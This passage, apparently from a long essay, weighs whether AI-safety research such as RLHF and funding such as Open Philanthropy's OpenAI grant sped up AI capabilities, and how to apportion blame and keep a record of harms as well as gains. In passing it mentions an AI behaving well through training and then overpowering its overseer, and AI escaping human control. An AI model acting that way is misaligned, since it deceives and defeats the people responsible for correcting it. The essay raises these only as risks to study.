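ChatGPT alarmed many people who had ignored earlier warnings, so accelerating capabilities brought some safety work forward. Christiano thought it might even be good for people to take notice earlier. But some work can't go faster just because more people care about it. *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these, but the other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years from start to finish.

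If AGI is 26 years away and some projects take 25 years regardless of funding, there is one year to spare. Losing two years leaves 24, which is too few to finish them. In this model, losing a week does no harm until the spare year is gone, and enormous harm after that. The post concludes that when research is defended as helping alignment more than capabilities, it usually does more harm than good. The 25-year projects are hypothetical, but laws, treaties and trust between governments do take time that money can't easily replace.

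Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the opposite emphasis. He assumes that safety progress is moderate until AGI exists, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. Progress is then very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, because a week of safety work achieves more just after AGI exists than before.

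But the benefit of early speed depends on someone being able to pause later. Habryka worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race and made regulation harder. If that race shortens a future pause by four weeks, and each of those weeks is worth 0.05 points, the loss is 0.2 points, more than twice the loss from eight early weeks at the illustrative rate. An estimate of w alone would not include this loss, because the date when AGI first exists might not change.

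Most of the acceleration blamed on ChatGPT came from 2023 on, through the investment that followed its release. Christiano's argument about 2018 is a fair defence of his own early research but a weaker one of the investment boom. He thought his research had left the world with a few days less to prepare, at a time when few people would have used them.

### Alignment that pleases customers

Bostrom's models and Christiano's defence both leave room for alignment research to reduce risk overall, but the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that much of it does. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that companies have a commercial reason to pay for alignment because customers, governments and the media all want AI systems to behave well. The work, he says, makes each generation of models more acceptable, which attracts more money and talent to build the next. His main example is RLHF,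 which made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots. He had argued before that newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse in 2016.

On this account, alignment raises w because it works. Nielsen also thinks s is smaller than alignment researchers believe. He thinks the main danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever has it, including the power to design a virus or another cheap means of mass killing. A well-behaved model at one company doesn't stop an army or a terrorist from adapting the same techniques for other purposes. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

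Nielsen proposes judging a project by whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He thinks extra effort nearly always does more good outside those companies. *Safety isn’t safety without a social model* makes the related point that the effect of a technical advance depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

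Nielsen probably overstates RLHF's part in ChatGPT's launch, given how much the free chat interface contributed. His low estimate of s also depends on which catastrophe one fears. He doesn't deny that an AI system could escape human control, and if that is a large share of the danger, a technique that prevents it could be worth several weeks. One reader suggested training superintelligence to refuse to develop technologies that human institutions can't handle. That would answer Nielsen only if every sufficiently capable system were trained this way, and he argues that they won't be.

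*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) treats commercial appeal as an advantage. An alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned system over an equally capable unaligned one. The tax is negative if alignment makes the system more capable. RLHF is again the leading example, because labs with little interest in safety adopted it to stay competitive. Another example is OpenAI's o1 model. The essay credits training that rewards each reasoning step for the model's gains in reasoning and its fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to harmful requests.

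The essay's authors had surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities. The survey is some evidence of opinion in the field, but many of these researchers would have had to give up their own projects if they had agreed that such work should be avoided.

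Commenters raised better objections. RLHF improves products partly because raters reward helpful answers, but refusing dangerous requests still makes them somewhat less useful. A company might also find a cheaper way to get the same capability, in which case the money it spent on alignment was a tax after all. And even if a technique improves today's models, a safe superintelligence may still be harder to build than a dangerous one.

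Still, a technique reduces risk only if labs use it. For example, one method might cost money, so that only one lab in five adopts it, and remove 0.02 points of risk without speeding up AI. Another might improve products, so that every lab adopts it, and remove 0.1 points while speeding up AI by four weeks. The second method is better as long as each week of acceleration adds less than 0.02 points of risk. At the illustrative rate of 0.01 points a week, it removes a net 0.06 points, three times as much as the first. At 0.03 points a week, it increases risk by a net 0.02 points.

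Some capabilities may even be worth advancing deliberately. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes improving language models' conceptual reasoning, meaning their reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as those in philosophy. The hope is that this would help safety research more than it helps AI development in general. A record that counted every capability gain as a loss would misjudge such a project if it succeeded. But it is easy to claim that almost any improvement to a model is useful for safety. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues that no piece of research is good or bad in itself, since its effect depends on what other researchers can build with it.

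### If earlier AI is a benefit

All these calculations assume that a lost week is a harm. Bostrom's paper challenges that assumption by considering only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

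(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. This is a threshold for average life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such a risk. His later models add safety progress, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and caution about gambling with one's life. They usually favour some delay when the starting risk is high, though often only a few years.

His starting point also gives a value for a single week of acceleration. About 170,000 people die every day, or 1.2 million a week. If superintelligence prevented nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, bringing it forward by a week would save up to 1.2 million people. An extra 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk is equivalent to 800,000 deaths, so the acceleration would be a net benefit. The benefit and harm are equal when a week of acceleration adds about 0.015 percentage points of risk, or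 about half that if superintelligence has only an even chance of going well. This threshold is within the range of guesses about r, so whether RLHF's acceleration was a loss or a gain could depend on the true value of r, which nobody knows.

The calculation overstates the benefit of speed, because new treatments take time to reach people and many deaths have causes that medicine can't fix quickly. It also leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and for people who count that as a loss, even a very small increase in risk outweighs a week of deaths. Bostrom leaves this impersonal view for later work, but notes that he showed in 2003 that it could justify very long delays. Most donors who fund work on AI risk because of the far future would therefore still count acceleration as a loss.

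In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and criticises Bostrom for arguing mostly in favour of it. Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that the AI race will kill him before he is 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people generally gain from an earlier launch of superintelligence because they have less time to wait, but that depends on how dangerous the launch is. Someone of any age who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to hurry towards it.

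### Uncertainty and hindsight

A funder unsure whether acceleration is harmful can still calculate an expected value. Suppose there is a 70% chance that each week of acceleration adds 0.02 points of risk, and a 30% chance that it brings benefits equivalent to removing 0.01 points. The average is a harm of 0.011 points a week, close to the illustrative rate. But if the work accelerated capabilities by eight weeks and its safety gain was between zero and 0.1 points, the net result could be anything from 0.16 points worse to 0.18 points better. A reader who sees only an average close to zero might conclude that the work hardly mattered.

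Such wide ranges also make self-deception easy. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warned that researchers can use netting to reach any conclusion and will want to find that their own work is good. A funder reviewing its own grants has the same temptation. One safeguard is to choose r before looking at any grant and use the same value for all.

The verdict on a grant also depends on when it is judged. Suppose that in 2017 a funder expected a project to speed up capabilities by two weeks, adding 0.02 points of risk, and gave it an even chance of removing 0.1 points. The expected reduction was 0.05 points, so the expected net benefit was 0.03. If the project actually sped up capabilities by six weeks, adding 0.06 points, and removed only 0.01, it increased risk by 0.05 points overall. The decision could have been sensible even though the outcome was bad. Christiano's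 work partly fits this pattern, because he overestimated how soon debate and similar methods would work.

A fair record has to judge safety gains and accelerated capabilities by the same standard. In his list, Alexander credits RLHF for its eventual results, including its part in ChatGPT, which nobody could have foreseen in 2017. A funder who claims that success can't excuse the acceleration by saying nobody foresaw it. Hindsight can show how much money arrived and which labs used a technique, but if no catastrophe happens, nobody will learn whether the risk had been 5% or 50%.

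### Harms that credit should not cancel

Adding up risks also implies that enough good can make up for any harm, which most people reject in at least some cases. FTX's customers still had a claim to their stolen money even though Bankman-Fried's foundation had given some of it to worthy causes. Similarly, a lab that hides a known danger from the public, or a grantee who deceives the people whose work they use, wrongs particular people, and a fall in extinction risk elsewhere doesn't make up for that.

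Ordinary acceleration is harder to treat as a harm that no benefit can outweigh. It imposes a small risk on everyone without their consent, but so do many accepted activities, and such a rule would forbid almost any alignment research that companies might use. Specific abuses are stronger candidates. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit* (2026) argues that governments and others can use the methods that stop a model from producing harmful text to suppress information and manipulate the public. If a government used a funded technique to silence its critics, counting the weeks of acceleration and the extinction risk removed would leave out the harm to those critics.

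A single net figure works best when a funder with a settled view of r is choosing between similar projects, such as two interpretability grants. Making that choice involves netting even if the funder never writes the numbers down. Separate columns for acceleration, safety gains and other harms are more useful when readers disagree about how to value a week of acceleration, or when one entry rests on much better evidence than another. Both conditions apply to RLHF. Someone who agrees with Bostrom and someone who agrees with Habryka could draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate of four to eight weeks.

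Netting also makes very different projects look alike. A technique that added 0.08 points of risk and removed 0.08 would be recorded as zero, the same as a paper nobody read. The funder could learn from the technique, perhaps that a later release or a narrower audience would have kept most of the benefit, but a zero in the record gives the funder no reason to examine it.

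## Who bears responsibility for the harm

A net figure for RLHF covers everyone who helped to create and sell it. A funder's record should include only that funder's share, so somebody has to decide how many of the lost weeks to attribute to the funder. Whether the funder deserves blame is a separate, moral question. A foundation may cause great harm without deserving blame if nobody could have suspected that the project was dangerous, and it may deserve blame for recklessly backing a dangerous project even if the project happens to fail and harms no one.

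### Dividing ten lost weeks

The obvious measure of responsibility is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given party, but it can miss the combined effect of several parties. Suppose a product comes out 10 weeks early if a lab and at least one of two others, a funder and a research team, take part, and all three do. The lab was necessary, so its counterfactual impact is 10 weeks. Without the funder, the lab and the team would still have brought the product out early, so the funder's impact is zero, and the team's is zero for the same reason. Yet if the funder and the team had both stayed out, the product would have come out 10 weeks later.

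*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact. When every party is indispensable, counterfactual impact errs in the opposite direction and gives each of them credit for the whole result. Christiano made this complaint about crediting ChatGPT with $10 billion.

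Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory named after Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the parties joining one at a time and gives each party whatever change its arrival makes, averaged over every possible order. In the example, one arrival in each order makes all the difference:

| Order of joining | Whose arrival brings the product forward |
|---|---|
| Lab, funder, team | Funder |
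| Lab, team, funder | Team |
| Funder, lab, team | Lab |
| Funder, team, lab | Lab |
| Team, lab, funder | Lab |
| Team, funder, lab | Lab |

The lab is decisive in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 10 × 4/6, or 6.67 weeks. The funder and the team are decisive in one order each and get 1.67 weeks apiece. The general formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

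where n is the number of parties, v(S) is the result that a group S would achieve alone, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out party i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group has joined before i.

Under the Shapley value, the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable parties get equal shares, and a party that never makes a difference gets nothing. Sempere adds a fourth condition, that results from separate steps can be added together, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four. In one of his examples, ten people each copy OpenAI's GPT-2 model and release it, and the first release does all the damage. None of them is to blame when judged by counterfactual impact, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the harm.

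A replaceable funder therefore still has an entry, but a smaller one. If there were nine interchangeable funders and no research team, the lab's share would rise to nine weeks and each funder's would fall to about 0.11 weeks.

The result also depends on who counts as a separate party, as Sempere acknowledges. If the lab relies on an irreplaceable computing supplier, the funder's share drops from 1.67 weeks to 0.83. If the funder and the team count as one organisation, their combined share rises from 3.33 weeks to five. A funder could reduce its share of the harm from ChatGPT to almost nothing by counting enough chip makers, cloud companies and engineers as separate parties, though this would also reduce its share of any safety gain to almost nothing.

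### Choosing a grant and judging one

Sempere also thinks donors should use Shapley values to decide what to fund. Suppose two donors with $1,000 each can either fund one project together, worth 15 units of good, or fund separate projects worth 10 each. If both choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, so it looks better to each of them, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. The Shapley value of each gift to the joint project is 7.5, so donors who compare Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

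A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this advice fails if the other donor has already paid for half the joint project. The remaining $1,000 will then produce 15 units there or 10 elsewhere, and a donor who counts only half of the 15, or 7.5, will choose the worse option. The critic drew on Parfit (1984). *Five Mistakes In Moral Mathematics* argues against the simpler idea that each person does an equal share of the good that a group does. In one of its cases, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. A fifth person who joined would be credited with an equal share of 20 lives, but would save nobody and leave the ten to die.

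Defenders answered that a payment already made is part of the circumstances, so a correct Shapley calculation gives the second donor all 15 units. One added that other funders' decisions are rarely that fixed, because large donors watch each other and adjust their budgets. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls Shapley values "indisputably correct" when people are cooperating, and warns that careless counterfactual reasoning leads donors to miscount their own contribution.

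That is too strong, because the method is only one way to divide blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several and finds that each has a drawback. Counterfactual impact can assign too much blame. The Shapley value divides the whole harm among the parties but fails a condition on how blame should respond to performance. The paper's own method takes every combination of parties, calculates how much harm they could have prevented by acting differently, divides that equally among those who matter to the outcome, and averages the results. In the example of the early product, it assigns 3.3 weeks to the lab and 1.9 weeks each to the funder and the team, leaving 2.9 weeks unassigned.

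The critics are right that a funder choosing its next grant should ask what its money will change, given what others are likely to do. Shapley values are better suited to a record of past work, and even one of their critics on the forum said they could help judge a track record.

### If RLHF was coming anyway

Whichever method a funder uses, it has to apply the same one to the good and the harm. If RLHF would have been developed anyway, its funders get neither the credit for its safety gains nor the blame for accelerating capabilities.

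Suppose the early product also removed 0.12 percentage points of extinction risk, and each lost week adds 0.01 points. The funder gets zero for both under counterfactual impact. It gets a sixth of both under Shapley value, so it removes 0.02 points and adds about 0.017, a net reduction of 0.0033 points. A funder that used Shapley value for its safety gain and counterfactual impact for its harm would claim a reduction of 0.02 points, which is six times too high.

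In 2023, a commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF was neutral at best if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. He thought this was the main effect of most work in science and engineering. By the commenter's logic, he said, scaling up language models would also make no difference to the arrival of AGI, since someone would have done it eventually. He added that if RLHF was not inevitable, its harm still had to be weighed against its benefits.

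Christiano's reply is right about inevitability, because an early start can be worth a lot. But critics can use the same reasoning to argue that acceleration matters. A technique can arrive much earlier, though, without bringing powerful AI forward by nearly as much. Suppose safety researchers had RLHF two years early and AGI came four weeks sooner as a result. They would gain 104 weeks of learning and lose four, so they would break even if an average early week were worth a 26th of a lost week. If only ten of the 104 weeks taught them anything, each of those ten would need to be worth 40% of a lost week. Christiano found that most of the follow-up methods needed models larger than GPT-3, so the useful part of his head start was probably short.

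What researchers learn early also matters. *A note about differential technological development* says that many people can share the work of observing how models behave, unlike the work of building a new theory. RLHF mainly helped with observation, so on this view a larger field could have learned later most of what researchers learned by starting early.

Christiano's best answer is that a demonstration of the danger could persuade researchers. He expected most machine learning researchers to find it extremely compelling if a weak AI system behaved well through a long period of training and then overpowered a weak overseer. If the demonstration came two years earlier, people would have two more years to change research priorities and write laws.

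The record can still treat the safety gain and the acceleration differently if the evidence supports it. Christiano wanted developers to use a cleaner method, with a reward they could adjust, instead of cruder fixes. If cruder fixes would have sold just as well, the acceleration would have happened without his work, but part of the safety gain would not. But if companies needed RLHF to launch a chatbot, as Habryka believed, and most of the safety research had to wait for bigger models anyway, the early work caused acceleration and brought little safety research forward.

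*A note about differential technological development* adds that mainstream research is less likely to change the timetable much, because someone else will probably have the same idea within months or years. Stranger research usually changes nothing but occasionally changes a lot. The claim that a technique was coming anyway is therefore most believable for mainstream techniques such as RLHF, and their funders also have the weakest claim to full credit.

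### Blame without a difference

"Someone else would have done it" is an old excuse. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of an essay on that excuse, describes a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job.

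Parfit's simplest case against the excuse has two people who shoot a man at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Neither made any difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. In 1984 Parfit's explanation was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He defined the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. (The film star Fred Astaire could have acted differently too, but adding him to the group explains nothing.)

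In the example of the early product, the lab alone is the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, so the funder and the team escape responsibility. But if the lab was certain to go ahead with whichever partner it could find, only the funder and the team could have prevented the harm, and only by refusing together. Neither is then excused by the fact that refusing alone would have changed nothing.

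Parfit later gave up this explanation. *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft (Parfit 1988), argues that blame depends on what each person intended and had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, both attempted murder, and neither deserves leniency just because the other also fired. Blame shouldn't depend on luck, so a failed murderer is as guilty as a successful one.

On this view, safety researchers are less to blame than Glover's scientist. Someone who develops RLHF to start research on harder problems, and reasonably believes that others are about to develop it anyway, isn't trying to speed up AI. But Parfit also thought that people ought to refuse if they would lose nothing by it and there is the slightest chance that enough others will refuse too. Christiano would have given up the early learning he wanted, and Open Philanthropy its seat on OpenAI's board, so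 the case against them depends on how much those were worth.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, turn the question of refusing together into a formula. Their example is 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do it, so each can say that restraint would be pointless. They judge the group by what it could have achieved through coordination, and at what cost:

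blame = (p₁ − p₂) × (N − c) / N

Here p₁ is the probability of the harm as things stood, p₂ is its probability if the group had coordinated, c is the extra cost of coordinating, and N sets how heavily that cost counts as an excuse. If an agreement could have cut the chance of a hurried chatbot launch from 90% to 50%, with c at 25 and N at 100, the group's blame is 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.3. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide this blame among the members by Shapley value.

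The people around OpenAI's early work could hardly claim that coordinating was too difficult, since Karnofsky, Christiano and Dario Amodei lived in the same house. But they had no comparable way to reach an agreement with Google or Microsoft, so even complete agreement among safety-minded people might have reduced the chance of a race only slightly.

### Complicity and the choices of others

Other people's decisions came between the grant or the research and the harm. OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and Google and Microsoft chose to race. Gardner, a legal philosopher, distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong, from accomplices, who make a difference through what the principals do. Because accomplices still make a difference, the lab's free choice doesn't cancel the contribution of those who helped it, though it makes the lab more directly responsible.

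Some philosophers think people can be complicit in a harm without making any difference to it. In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) lists ordinary ways of being connected to a wrong, including owning shares in a company that does business in a country that jails dissenters, and helping to design a car that its maker knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. An investor in an AI company and a researcher whose technique goes into its products are in similar positions. Kutz holds people accountable for harm they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". Pauer-Studer (2018) explains that this conflicts with the common beliefs that people are responsible only for harm they made a difference to and only for what they could control.

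In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine applies the principle to the bombing of Dresden, where no single airman affected the number of deaths. Levine thinks the airmen still owe something that a person at home in Iowa does not, such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. Blaming people in this sense means expecting them to acknowledge what they took part in, not necessarily punishing them.

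Whether Kutz's principle covers a safety funder depends on what counts as taking part. Open Philanthropy intended to support OpenAI and make it more careful, not to join a race. Lawson (2013) argues that the principle is too narrow and that people are blameworthy if they knowingly participate in a collective harm. Open Philanthropy knew that OpenAI spent most of its effort on advancing AI, so the grant comes much closer to fitting Lawson's version. A critic would still have to show that OpenAI's research was harmful and that Open Philanthropy should have known it.

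Reagle's *What is complicity?* describes one account on which a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to the harm others later do with it, without joining in their plans. Christiano's relation to ChatGPT is similar. A funder's relation to what former grantees do is weaker still. Mechanize's founders, for example, made their own plans after the grants had paid for different work.

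### Foresight, intention and control

The philosophers disagree about whether making a difference is necessary for blame, but most give some weight to what a party could foresee, what it intended and what it could control. The main parties come out quite differently:

| Party and decision | Could it foresee acceleration? | Did it intend acceleration? | What could it control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, funding OpenAI in 2017 | Yes, at least as a risk | No, though it expected extra money for OpenAI to do some good | The grant, then one board seat until 2021 |
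| Christiano, developing RLHF | Partly, but he expected a small commercial effect | No, he wanted to start work on harder problems | His own research, but not ChatGPT, which came out after he left |
| OpenAI, releasing ChatGPT | Yes, since it was already selling similar models | It intended to build and sell more capable AI | The product and its release date |
| Tallinn, investing in Anthropic | Yes, he worried about adding another competitor | No, but his shares gain value from it | The investment, but little afterwards, since he passed up a board seat |

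OpenAI bears the most responsibility on all three tests. Tallinn's position is harder to defend than a grantmaker's in one respect, because he stood to gain from Anthropic's commercial success, which required more capable models. An investor can sincerely regret the acceleration and still have a financial reason not to examine it too closely.

Lack of control is a weaker excuse than it looks for the funder and the investor, because both had complete control over whether to pay. Open Philanthropy knew when it made the grant that giving OpenAI general support meant giving up control over how the money affected AI. The board seat was supposed to compensate for this, so its value matters in judging both blame and the grant's results.

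Foresight also has to be judged by the evidence available at the time. In another of Parfit's mining cases, rescuers don't know which of two shafts holds ten trapped men. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third gate, although it is certain to turn out that another choice would have saved one more life. Similarly, a funder that splits its money between cautious and ambitious projects will always look in hindsight as if it should have done something else.

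### The demand for repercussions

In 2024, Fowler demanded that nobody who had recommended the OpenAI grant make decisions about AI safety again. He was assigning blame as well as judging results. He argued that decision makers who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have no "skin in the game". He named Karnofsky and Christiano, and suggested that objective outsiders re-examine potentially every major decision that those involved had helped make.

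Some participants broadly agreed with the criticism but not the penalty. One thought the grant reflected badly on those involved, but less so on Christiano, who had only been a technical adviser. Another wanted everyone who had promoted working with AI companies to retire, but saw no need to blame them, because they had reasons for their choice, even though it was wrong.

Another participant worried that if leaders lose their jobs over bets that go badly, while nobody notices the good bets they decline, they will learn to avoid risk. This participant suggested treating wasted money differently from money given to something whose negative impact was clear at the time, and punishing people only for the latter, if at all. Someone else doubted that repercussions would change much, since many of these decision makers already believed their own lives depended on getting AI right.

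Another proposal was to judge leaders by how they had treated dissent. Leaders who had been wrong could reasonably stay if they had called the decision difficult and acknowledged the other side, but not if they had used their influence to silence critics. On this test, Open Philanthropy's record is mixed. It disclosed its personal ties and said it expected some disagreements with OpenAI's leaders, but it did not mention the risk of speeding up AI.

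The main alternative to repercussions was a blameless review. One participant, who thought Fowler was scapegoating people, quoted Google's guidance for its engineers. The guidance borrows the idea from medicine and aviation. Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted on the information they had, and they look for what went wrong in the system. People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, so reviewers who start by accusing them may never find out what happened.

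The objector replied that blameless reviews work inside an organisation, where managers investigate the mistakes of their own staff, and asked to whom Karnofsky and Christiano are accountable. The advocate of blameless review conceded that this made a difference, and would have had more sympathy for a demand for an investigation or an apology. The objector also thought the threat to exclude Open Philanthropy's leaders was empty, because the organisation had too much influence over alignment funding for anyone to carry it out.

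Google can order its engineers to explain a failure, but the people who might suffer from faster AI can't order a private foundation to explain one. Open Philanthropy answered mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna. It could still learn something from conducting its own blameless review, but outsiders would have to trust it to investigate a decision its leaders made.

Christiano accepted a similar point about research in 2023, when a critic compared experiments that produce dangerous behaviour in AI systems to making viruses more infectious in order to study them. He said people are likely to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the least worried people choose to do it. He therefore thought external accountability and oversight were reasonable. Funders who choose their own grants and then judge the results have the same two biases.

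An outside reviewer of the 2017 grant would also struggle to get the facts. Forum participants suspected that some of the best-informed people, including former OpenAI staff, had signed agreements not to criticise the company.

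## How funders could keep a two-sided record

Suppose a research project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 12 units of harm. On average it does one unit of harm, since 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1. A funder who counts every loss as zero will value it at +5.

That funder will also rank projects wrongly. The gamble will look better than a project certain to do 3 units of good, and would look just as good if the possible harm were 1,200 units instead of 12. After ten such gambles, the funder could expect to report 50 units of good while leaving the world 10 units worse off. This can happen even if everyone is honest. If staff earn trust and bigger budgets from their successes and lose nothing when a project does harm, they have reason to prefer projects with large gains and large losses.

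### Markets that reward past impact

Impact markets would let investors profit from the same mistake. As *Impact Markets* on Astral Codex Ten explains, the founder of a charitable project sells shares in it to investors. If the project succeeds, a foundation repays them by buying the impact. For example, someone with a $1 million plan to end malaria in Senegal could raise the money from investors who expect the plan to work.

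Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt warned in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) that investors may pay a high price for a project that everyone expects to do harm on average. This is because a share is worth nothing whether the project does extreme harm or has no effect. The accidental harms they list include shortening AI timelines and intensifying competition between AI labs.

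One proposal is for foundations to pay for the good a project did or the good it could have been expected to do at the start, whichever is less. The gamble above had an expected value of −1, so its investors would get nothing even if it succeeded. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that enough buyers would follow this rule, because it is simpler to buy whatever impact one likes. One careless buyer can keep the price high, and the others can do little to lower it. Even careful buyers misjudge projects in hindsight, because a reckless project looks less reckless once it has worked.

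Betting against harmful projects wouldn't correct the price either. If shares have a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and are otherwise worthless, their expected value is $100,000, however much damage the project does in the other 90% of cases. Anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

Several commenters wanted investors to pay for harm. One suggested that investors post collateral, which a funder could destroy if the project turned out badly. If a project has an even chance of success, and investors gain 10 if it succeeds but lose a deposit of 12 if it fails, they can expect to lose 1 on average and will stay away. But the same deposit would also deter them from a project with an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 8 of harm, which does good on average.

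Another commenter preferred insurance that covers the full cost of the harm, which a trusted board would judge afterwards. In the discussion's example, Bob's project has a 50% chance of saving one person and a 50% chance of killing two. A fair premium would equal the value of one life, twice what Bob could expect to earn from selling the impact. Bob would have to buy the insurance at the start, because a policy bought after the project succeeded would cost almost nothing.

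Neither remedy would work well for AI catastrophes. No investor could post enough collateral to cover one, and no insurer has experience pricing them. The team behind one impact market replied that prize contests already reward past results without routinely causing catastrophes, and that the team could remove any project from its site. This is a fair defence of a small, supervised market, but it is much less reassuring for a large one that nobody controls.

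A foundation that lists only its successes creates a milder version of the same incentive. Its staff don't sell shares in their grants, but a good list helps them attract donors, and harm that nobody records doesn't count against them.

### The costs of counting losses

Recording losses can also lead to bad decisions. Nobody can identify a particular person hurt by a week of acceleration, and Christiano and Habryka disagreed widely about how many weeks of acceleration ChatGPT had caused. A funder who demands proof of harm will record almost none, while one who accepts any plausible story could record harm from nearly every alignment technique that companies use.

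Penalties can make staff too cautious. Suppose they count each unit of harm double because harm brings public criticism. A project with an even chance of 10 units of good or 6 of harm is worth 2 on average, but they will score it at −1 and reject it, and nobody will record the good it would have done. Practical research is especially exposed to this caution because reviewers can easily see how a company might use it. The problem for unusual research is that nobody can show in advance that it is harmless.

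A funder can also do too little. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its support for technical AI safety, though it committed about $50 million to such work in 2024. Berger blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants, so this isn't evidence that fear of spillover slowed the funding. But a record of harm from grants would have missed the mistake. A year later, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger warned that growth and work with more donors would tempt the organisation to become more risk-averse.

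Rough figures can also look more reliable than they are. GiveWell, which researches and funds global health programmes, gave charities numerical ratings in 2009 and 2010. It now lists the ratings among its mistakes because they "confused rather than clarified" its views. In July 2025 it published its first reviews of how past grants had performed, then found an error in one of its impact estimates 12 days later, according to *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025). Deaths averted by health programmes, which those reviews estimated, are far easier to study than weeks of acceleration. A funder who estimates acceleration should therefore give a range and say which figures are guesses.

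### What grantmakers do now

An early guide to Open Philanthropy's process included "potential risks or downsides" among the questions staff tried to answer about a grant. By March 2017 staff were using a more formal template. The current public guide, Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, lists the case for impact, expected challenges, the budget and logistics as topics to investigate, but not harm. Staff may still ask about harm internally.

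Coefficient Giving has discussed spillover publicly at least once. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, which closed in February 2026, it said it had seriously considered whether the projects might accelerate capabilities, for example by producing useful training data. It judged the net effect more likely to be positive, partly because it planned to spend only $8 million to $10 million and the projects would focus on applications instead of fundamental improvements to models. It did not estimate the acceleration, but it published more about spillover than it had when it funded OpenAI.

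Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research had a larger budget, about $40 million. Its *Request for Proposals* summarises 21 research areas and the reasons for choosing them, but does not discuss spillover. Some areas, such as practical uses of interpretability, have fairly obvious commercial applications.

Open Philanthropy originally planned to publish an in-depth review of each grant. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that it had dropped this plan because the result of a single long shot is not very informative. Staff would instead talk to grantees about every six months and record any impact, which Davis defined as having made the world better "(or worse)". One suggested unit was the percentage-point change in the likelihood of a global catastrophic risk over the next 50 years. Staff would also score their earlier predictions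 when considering a renewal.

Open Philanthropy therefore had most of the parts of a two-sided record in 2018. But it planned to publish findings mainly when they were especially informative, and a grant can go unscored if nobody proposes to renew it, as may have happened with OpenAI. Coefficient Giving says it still checks in with grantees about every six months and investigates again before each renewal, and it doesn't require formal written reports from most grantees.

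Its public summaries mostly describe successes. The 2026 letter lists the organisation's "biggest wins", including jumpstarting the field of AI safety, but has no list of harms. This is unsurprising, since the letter is partly an appeal to donors and job applicants. A year earlier, Berger expressed pride in Epoch AI's growing recognition one month before three of its researchers left to start Mechanize. The praise may have been deserved, but an assessment of a grantee can quickly become incomplete.

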